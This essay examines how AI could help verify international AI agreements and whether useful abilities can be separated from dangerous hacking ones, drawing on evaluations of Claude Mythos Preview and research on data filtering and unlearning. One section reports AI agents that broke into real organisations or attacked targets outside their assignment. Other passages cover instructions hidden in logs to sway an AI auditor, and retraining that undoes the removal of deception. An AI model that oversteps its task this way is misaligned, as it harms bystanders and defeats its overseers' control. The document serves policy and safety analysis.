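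Two reports from July 2025 describe how states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that the state is not doing undeclared work at either its declared data centres or hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so a monitoring regime is roughly as strong as the weaker one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of agreement states could verify at all.

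Neither report sorts the jobs by the AI skill they need, but the sorting follows fairly directly from what each job involves.

| Job | Main skill | Hacking ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Matching serial numbers, records and camera images | None |
| Reading satellite and power data | Pattern recognition | None |
| Classifying workloads | Pattern recognition | None |
| Auditing logs and re-running declared work | Reading code that may be deceptive | Some skill at finding software flaws |
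| Securing the inspection equipment | Finding flaws in hardware and software | Strong skill at finding flaws |
| Finding concealed projects by intrusion | Breaking into defended networks unnoticed | Offensive hacking |

Counting chips is mostly clerical work. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 2,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 150 of the declared chips at random and ask to see each one, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of picking at least one missing chip. More capable software would hardly improve on this. The result depends on whether the inspectors can enter the building and whether the state can pass off a fake as the missing chip. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to track, because the inspectors may have no record of where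 they went.

Software can search satellite images for buildings that look like data centres, but a state can build underground or underwater, or spread its work over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. Better image recognition won't reveal an underground building, but it may still help indirectly, because a state that has to hide from satellites needs specialist contractors, any of whom might reveal the project.

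At declared sites, power readings may show whether chips are training a model or serving users, though not which model they are training. Inspectors can also compare a site's power use with what its declared work should need. If this comparison has a 5% margin of error, a site with 100,000 chips could hide work on 5,000 of them, enough for a large project under Baker and colleagues' definition (thousands of chips running for several months). To narrow the margin, inspectors need better sensors and a better understanding of how chips use power, neither of which would help an attacker much.

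Auditing is the first of these jobs to draw on a listed dangerous capability. Inspectors could re-run random pieces of a declared training run on computers they trust, to check whether they get nearly the same results. Someone cheating could design data and code that make a false declaration pass this test. To catch this, an AI auditor has to find what is wrong with code written by a clever adversary, and a system that does this well will probably also find flaws in ordinary software.

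The auditor also sees a state's most valuable secrets. One way to protect them is to run the audit on a computing cluster that both sides guard, where the inspectors run the machines and the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. If each test can release only a pass or a fail, 1,000 tests release at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a leading model's weights take up many billions of bytes. An AI auditor could therefore be very capable and still have almost no way to leak what it reads. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues more generally that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

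### Securing the inspection equipment

The inspected state worries that a sensor in a data centre is a spying device, and the inspectors worry that the state has tampered with it. Both therefore want somebody to attack the sensor's design thoroughly before they rely on it.

The history of secure hardware suggests they are right to want this. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel and AMD security features in 2024. Specialists told them that chip companies rarely ask the leading security laboratories to test their products. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million leading AI chips would cost $120 billion.

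Partly for this reason, Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices with narrow purposes, for example in the networking equipment, to new features inside the AI chips. They think engineers could design, build and install such devices in perhaps several months of focused work, without the most advanced manufacturing. They also think that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. States still lack tested equipment, and an AI that finds flaws cheaply would speed up the testing.

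Such an AI can find the device's weaknesses by working on a copy in a laboratory, without entering anyone's network. The resulting list is still dangerous, because someone cheating on the agreement could use it to blind a sensor before engineers repair it. Restricting the AI's output doesn't help, since the engineers need the same information. A treaty secretariat would have to control who reads the list, and decide whether all the parties get it at once or only the engineers.

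### Breaking into a rival's network

A state that suspects a hidden project could also try to hack into it. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work, including hacking, as one of six separate ways to verify compliance, and it doesn't need the other side's permission. Harack and colleagues accept that hacking can reveal important information but think it unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to details of everything a rival's data centres compute.

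An international inspectorate would probably not hack states to monitor an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which already hack each other with or without a treaty. Giving an international body the power to spy would also expose its members to new risks.

If chip tracing, whistleblowers and human spies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, a treaty that relied on them without cyber intrusion would have an 87.5% chance of exposing it. Adding intrusion, with its own independent 50% chance, would raise the total to about 94%, a useful but not decisive gain. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state with strict security is harder to catch by every method.

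The case for using hacking to monitor agreements may get stronger as AI takes over more research. OpenAI named 287 people as contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have had hundreds of potential whistleblowers. A project staffed mostly by AI agents would have far fewer, and governments might turn to hacking to get the information that whistleblowers could have provided.

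Of the six jobs, intrusion supports the objection most strongly. A system is useful for breaking into a secret project only if it can beat the best security that a state has, and a system that could do so reliably would come close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. The usefulness threshold for this job is therefore about as high as the danger threshold, or higher. The thresholds are harder to place for auditing and for securing equipment, which require skill at finding flaws but not necessarily at exploiting them. Deployed systems provide some evidence on how far a system can have the first skill without the second.

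### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, in April 2026. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It could also build exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to build an exploit overnight, and it had finished by morning.

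The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The first two rows come from Anthropic, and the last two from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |
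| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attacks finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, all of them real, but it could do little to exploit them. So for a short time the best available models were good enough to help secure inspection equipment but still poor at building attacks. The objection denies that this kind of gap between usefulness and danger exists. The gap closed at the frontier within months, when Mythos Preview arrived. An inspectorate could have gone on using Opus 4.6, which was no more dangerous than before, but a cheat with a newer model might have found flaws in the sensors that Opus 4.6 had missed.

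In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was the "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. They were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have this ability, that it emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. No developer has given clearer support for the *bundling* claim.

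However, Anthropic did not publish an experiment that separates the causes, such as a comparison with a model that had improved at reasoning but not at code. A model that has practised writing and repairing a lot of software has probably also practised much of what finding security flaws requires, even if none of that practice was labelled "security". The account is therefore good evidence that skill at programming brings skill at hacking, but much weaker evidence that skill at mediation would. A log auditor has to read code, so it would very likely become better at hacking too.

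The costs also favour defensive use. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A treaty secretariat could easily afford to spend that on each of its sensors. Repair was much slower than discovery. When Anthropic published its account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because people were checking the reports by hand. These reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, of which Mythos Preview had found 271.

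### Attacks on simulated networks

The 32-step attack in the table takes place on a "cyber range", a practice network in which a model starts with a foothold and tries to take over everything. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises on single skills. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

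These ranges are easier to attack than real networks because they have no defenders watching for intruders, they lack some of the usual security tools, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A concealed military data centre would have one of the best-defended networks in the world, and an intruder there would above all have to avoid setting off alarms. The range results are therefore much stronger evidence that AI could attack ordinary companies than that it could catch a treaty violator by hacking.

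Progress since then has been quick. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute as reporting in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. The same version also finished a different range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

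According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. Nobody yet knows whether their results are the start of a new trend or a single jump.

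The pace matters because inspection equipment stays in place for years. A doubling every eight months is growth of about 2.8 times a year, and a doubling every 4.7 months is nearly six times. A sensor that withstands every attack when it is installed may face much stronger attackers before anyone replaces it. An inspectorate would have to keep testing its devices with models close to the frontier, so the ability a model needs to be useful for finding flaws in them keeps rising.

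### Smaller and specialised flaw-finders

Several projects suggest that finding flaws might not require a model like Mythos Preview. If it did, an inspectorate would have to handle a very dangerous system just to test its own sensors.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, ended in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic's announcement. In the final, automated systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and tried to repair them. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Most of the teams' own work went into combining language models with older tools for analysing software.

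Big Sleep, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory and security researchers, is a similar system. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. The researchers had given it recent changes to the program as a starting point. In July 2025 Google said that its analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use another SQLite flaw, and that Big Sleep had then located it. In both cases, people or other tools had narrowed the search.

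Only the software in these systems is specialised. Big Sleep uses Google's general language models, and the DARPA finalists used commercial ones, so their operators still depended on models with many other abilities. But those models were far weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks, which again suggests that a system can be useful for finding flaws well before its underlying model is very good at hacking.

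Tests with very small models go further and are more controversial. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and showed it to cheap models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one small model fully explained it. The rankings also changed from test to test. One model that assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly called the faulty OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concluded that the surrounding system, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model.

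Critics objected to the words "isolated the relevant code". A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had also given the models hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave larger models the right files without hints and asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none identified either flaw.

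False alarms are an even bigger problem. At a reader's suggestion, Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If a program had 1,000 functions and one was faulty, a model that always detected real flaws but raised false alarms on two-thirds of sound functions would flag 667 functions, and only one of those warnings would be correct. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because repaired code looks a lot like faulty code and is harder to judge. One model, with 5.1 billion active parameters, neither missed the flaw nor raised a false alarm, but three runs on one function are weak evidence.

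Fort also asked the models only to reason about how an exploit might work, not to build a working one. He accepts that models like Mythos Preview may differ in their ability to invent a new way around an obstacle. AISLE sells a competing product, so it has an interest in concluding that the model matters less than the system around it. AISLE says its own system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished with it, but this claim is about AISLE's full system, which has used models from several companies, not about small models by themselves. The Decoder covered two outside replication attempts and notes that neither disputes Mythos Preview's overall performance.

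So the tests do not show that a small model can replace a large one for searching an unfamiliar operating system. But the designers of inspection equipment can keep its code short, they know every line of it, and they can give it to the model one function at a time. The "isolated code" that made Fort's test unrealistic for an attacker would be normal for an inspectorate. There would also be far fewer warnings than for a whole operating system, so the inspectorate's engineers could check every one.

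A small model is probably enough, then, for a first check of a simple sensor. The final check is harder because the inspectorate has to find every serious flaw, while a cheat needs only one and may have a model like Mythos Preview. For that check, the inspectorate would want to use the available model that is best at finding flaws, under tight control, or a version that is less able to attack, if developers can make one.

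### Systems that went beyond their task

Tight control has failed several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

The third case took place entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported in September that the AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. In some runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment.

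All of these systems had bounded tasks, but as the objection predicts, the bounds did not limit their abilities. The bounds also failed to limit what the systems did, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to restrain a capable system by giving it a modest task.

Misconfiguration explains how tests at Anthropic could reach real organisations. It may also explain some of the models' behaviour, because a model led to mistake real targets for practice ones has little reason to hold back. Better configuration would prevent such accidents. But misconfiguration can't explain the Astra result, since the institute controlled the whole simulation and the attacked targets were outside the assignment.

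A test that counts only completed attacks can make a more skilful model look more inclined to exceed its task. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the other always succeeds, the first will complete attacks in 6% of runs and the second in 30%, although their propensity to attack is the same. Testers can separate propensity from skill by counting attempts as well as successes.

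In hacking, a system's capability is harder to separate from its affordances than in the other governance tasks. Getting better at forecasting does not give a system new permissions, but getting better at hacking may give it more access, because most limits on an AI agent's access are themselves software, such as a password, a filter or a wall between two programs. The better a system is at finding flaws in software, the less its makers can rely on these limits.

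Physical limits are more dependable, and most monitoring can be done within them. A system that looks for flaws in a sensor can work in a room with no network connection and deliver its report on paper. Power readings can travel from a data centre to a classifier over a one-way cable. An AI auditor in a jointly guarded cluster can be limited to answering "pass" or "fail". These limits also protect against a cheat who hides instructions to the AI in the logs it reads, a trick like one that won points in the MIT negotiation competition. Even if the instructions worked, the auditor could do little more than give a wrong answer, which a second auditor might catch.

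Intrusion can't have limits of this kind, because the system has to reach the rival's network to do its job. An agency that used AI to search for a hidden training run would be releasing a very capable hacking system onto the internet with written instructions, and the cases of 2026 give little reason to expect that the system would stay within its assigned targets. If it entered the network of a hospital or a missile command, the rival might not believe that this was an accident. That is a large risk to take for a few extra percentage points of detection when the treaty is meant to reduce the danger of war.

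## Attempts to remove dangerous abilities and keep useful ones

An inspectorate that tests its own sensors would like a model that can find flaws but can't exploit them, and a treaty secretariat would like a mediator that knows nothing about viruses or hacking. Several research groups have tried to build models that lack certain abilities. Their experiments test *bundling* most directly, because the researchers change one ability in a model and then measure the others.

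Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, or confine that knowledge during training to parts of the network that they later delete. These methods differ mainly in how easily someone can undo them.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns its facts from text, so the simplest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to remove the text about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two steps:

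1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents used for initial training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of hazardous biology. They did no worse than the others on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

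The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back, as someone who had downloaded the model might. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about hazardous biology, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods could withstand. But this attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the datasets and tests their work relied on, which might stop an amateur but which a government could easily afford.

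Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing facts. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. This is partly an advantage for risk communication, because a system that briefs legislators on engineered viruses has to understand the report it is given, and might do so without knowing enough to help a terrorist. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could explain a difficult assessment or notice mistakes in it.

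Removing whole documents from training data also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to do anything dangerous. For example, they could remove the description of a skin disease from an article about the war in Syria and keep the rest.

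The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about a 30th. Scores on medical exams fell to roughly chance. Scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall. The removal became more effective as the models grew, although all of them were tiny by current standards.

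### Unlearning after training

Filtering can't help a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented a test for dangerous knowledge and a way to remove it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Ren and colleagues later compared scores on the test with general capability.

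The removal method, known as RMU, trains the finished model a little more. This training aims to make the model's internal activity resemble a random pattern when the model reads hazardous text, so that it can't use what it reads, and to leave that activity unchanged when the text is harmless. RMU takes little compute, and for a time it was among the best methods available.

Later tests found that the effects of RMU, which scrambles a model's response to hazardous text, were easy to reverse. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to restore medical knowledge to their token-filtered model as to a model treated with RMU, and the gap grew with model size. Retraining on harmless text can also undo some methods of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a newer method that also scrambles these responses, quickly stopped working when they trained the model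 on ordinary Wikipedia articles. An agency that adapted such a model to its own documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

A likely explanation comes from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote. Extra training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place, so a little more training can remove the wrapper. If so, unlearning is poor evidence against bundling, because a model that keeps its useful abilities after unlearning may have kept the dangerous ones as well.

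Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous facts supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods, but every combination failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

When a model trains on a piece of text, the training software calculates a small adjustment to each of its parameters. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed blocking some of these adjustments, so that the model learns a chosen subject only in a chosen part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method, which now works like this:

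1. The developers reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, only the reserved parts change.
3. When it trains on text labelled harmless, the reserved parts are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When it trains on text with no clear label, the whole network can change.
5. After training, the developers set the reserved parts to zero.

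The fourth step makes the method tolerant of labelling errors. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology article also changes mostly those parts, whereas training on an article that a filter missed changes the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same standard in other subjects. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for one treated with RMU. The researchers were able to delete this knowledge and keep most of the rest, which is evidence against a strong form of bundling, at least for factual subjects in small models.

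In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, Lisp. The owner can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Filtering the training data would need a new training run for each version. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject.

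The method worked better than filtering when half the training text had no labels. Without the modules, the model predicted text in the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. In small models, much of the ability that remains at 60% is probably a general command of language rather than knowledge of those subjects.

A modular model would suit governance work well. A mediator could run with every module off, a pandemic agency could have the virology module, and engineers who test sensors could have the cybersecurity module. But the cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared part of the network learned from a large collection of computer code. With the module off, the general improvements that Carlini and colleagues credited for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would probably all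 remain in the shared part. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether they could break into systems. They also warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

### Facts and skills

Biology is well suited to filtering because most of its dangerous content is factual. A fact about a virus appears in a small share of documents, usually near words that a blocklist can catch. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour.

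A model can learn the skills of persuasion, strategy and reasoning about other minds from almost any text about people. Novels, court judgments, business letters and football reports all describe people trying to work out what others want and influence what those others do. In an invented example, a developer might remove dangerous biology by discarding 8% of its documents, but might have to discard half of them to remove everything that teaches how people influence each other. The remaining half would be full of manuals and tables, and a model trained on it would struggle to understand what its users were asking for, much as Kumar and Garrabrant expected of a system without models of people.

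Even in medicine, Rathi and Radford's filter looked for text about the subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. The two largely coincide for a body of facts but may differ greatly for a skill. For example, a story that never mentions deception can still show how a lie works. Rathi and Radford suggest tracing which training text improves an ability and removing it. If the same text improved both manipulation and tact, tracing would reveal the overlap but would not provide a way to remove one ability and keep the other.

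However, some of the danger in a strategic AI comes from the facts it knows. Rathi and Radford propose filtering out information about how developers test and monitor AI systems, which a scheming model could use to avoid detection. An AI that mediates a fishing dispute doesn't need this information, but one that audits training runs or makes forecasts to advise on AI policy probably does.

### Removing social reasoning

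A few experiments have disabled social skills in finished models. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In one of their test stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam thinks is in it.

Researchers found the parameters that most affected models' answers to theory-of-mind questions, excluded those most important for ordinary language, and replaced the rest of them with average values. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters was enough to damage its theory of mind. But most of the affected models also became worse at reproducing a sequence of words in order and scored lower on a broad test of knowledge and understanding.

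The damaged parameters seem to help a model keep track of where words are in a text, so they do not appear to be a separate centre for social reasoning. In models that handle word positions differently, the researchers found no set of parameters whose loss did similar damage.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a model most involved in theory of mind also made it worse at understanding implied meaning and at keeping track of people and objects in a text. Performance on other tasks fell less consistently. An AI mediator with those parts disabled would be harder to use for manipulation, but it might also lose track of which state had offered what, or fail to recognise that "we would find that difficult" means no.

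Both experiments support the idea that social reasoning uses some of the same parts of a network as skills that governance work needs. But they are crude tests, because damaging a trained network can't show whether different training could have produced one skill without the other. No published experiment appears to have removed persuasion or strategic planning from a model and then tested how well it could mediate, forecast or explain. The closest substitutes are the trials in which post-training changed persuasiveness, but most of those were designed to increase it.

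### Removing deception

Developers have had more success changing how models tend to use their social skills. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that safety training could stop models from claiming to be conscious without harming their theory of mind. Deception is a harder case, because a model that stops lying still has to understand the people it could deceive.

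In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove deception from two 32-billion-parameter models. They collected questions that a model answered truthfully when asked neutrally but falsely when its operator's instructions pressured it, for example by telling it to agree with the user. The simplest remedy was to train the model to give its neutral answer under pressure too.

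This removed nearly all the deception, but the models also learned to ignore their instructions. Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the model's reasoning stating that there is pressure and that it will not change the answer. PACT also trains the model to follow harmless instructions, including instructions to keep a secret. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for QwQ-32B and the second is for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

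| | Original models | Simple remedy | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure | 67%, 50% | 0.7%, 2.5% | 1.0%, 2.5% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27, 28 | 2, 2 | 28, 25 |
| Harmless operator instructions followed | 94%, 82% | 75%, 55% | 94%, 81% |

The simple remedy would have made a model unfit to mediate. A mediator that holds five states' fallback positions must be both honest and discreet, and these models gave away 28 of their 30 secrets. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect the problem, so a secretariat that relied on them would have discovered it during the talks. PACT shows that a model can be truthful without losing its discretion.

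However, ten steps of retraining on deceptive examples undid most of PACT's effect. By an automatic count, deception returned to 59% in QwQ-32B and 79% in the DeepSeek model, compared with 71% and 63% before treatment. A version of the simple remedy designed to resist this attack held up better, but it made the models even more likely to ignore their instructions. The training had made the models less likely to deceive but had not removed the ability, so a state with its own copy of such a mediator could make it deceptive again with very little effort.

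Gradient routing might eventually do better. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to unwanted behaviour that models with up to 8 billion parameters pick up during reinforcement learning.

### Selective reduction in Claude Opus 4.7

In its announcement of the commercial model Claude Opus 4.7, reposted online as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability.

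The results look encouraging at first. Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reported that the model was more capable overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but had similar cyber abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. The account of Mythos Preview suggests that better programming brings better hacking. If that were always true, Opus 4.7's large improvement in programming should have made it better at hacking too.

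But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of this was due to the company's efforts. Suppose Opus 4.6 scored 20 on a hacking test and Opus 4.7 scored 21. The other improvements alone might have raised the score to 35, in which case the efforts removed 14 points, or only to 21, in which case they achieved nothing. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained in the same way but without the attempted reduction.

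Holding hacking ability down may be difficult, judging by the next model. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests. With safeguards, the two were about the same, so usable hacking ability stayed level while the underlying ability rose. Opus 4.8 was still well behind Mythos Preview.

An inspectorate would also need to know which cyber skills the training had reduced. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and an inspectorate couldn't tell from a single verdict of "similar" whether this is still true of Opus 4.7.

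### One model with several levels of access

Companies can also leave an ability in place and control who uses it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes a Cyber Verification Program that accompanied them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in a single system card in June 2026, are one model with different safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions.

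A company can leave a model's useful and dangerous abilities together and give access only to approved users. This avoids the technical problem of separating the abilities, and approved users lose none of them. However, the complete model is still on the company's computers, where a thief could take it, and the company has to judge correctly who deserves access.

The public versions would hinder a treaty inspectorate, because a filter that stopped a cheat from looking for weaknesses in a sensor would also stop the inspectorate's engineers. The inspectorate would need the unrestricted version, and would then depend on a private company based in one of the countries it inspects. That country's government might order the company to withdraw access during a dispute. Other treaty members would also want to know whether the company could read the list of flaws the model had found.

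The inspectorate could ask for its own copy of the complete model, run it in a sealed room and share the results under the treaty's rules. It would then no longer depend on the company's daily cooperation, but it would have to protect the copy from its members' intelligence services, which few international bodies have experience doing. If the developer had built the model in modules, the inspectorate could keep the complete copy and give its members copies without the dangerous modules. Unlearning would be a poor way to make the members' copies, because any member could restore the missing abilities.

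When a dangerous ability consists mostly of facts, developers can filter those facts out of a model's training data and make them available separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a database of sensitive knowledge for the filtered model to consult. A treaty body could restrict access to the database and let everyone use the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, which a developer could make fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material. Neither plan would produce a safe model that specializes in finding software flaws, because that ability depends too much on general programming and reasoning skills.

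A government doesn't need privileged access for mediation and risk communication, because ordinary commercial models already have the necessary social skills. A filtered model might be the best choice for five states that distrust each other, since each could run and inspect its own copy without gaining much knowledge of weapons. But the model could still persuade people, so one of the states could use its copy to write propaganda even if biology were filtered out and cyber requests were restricted.
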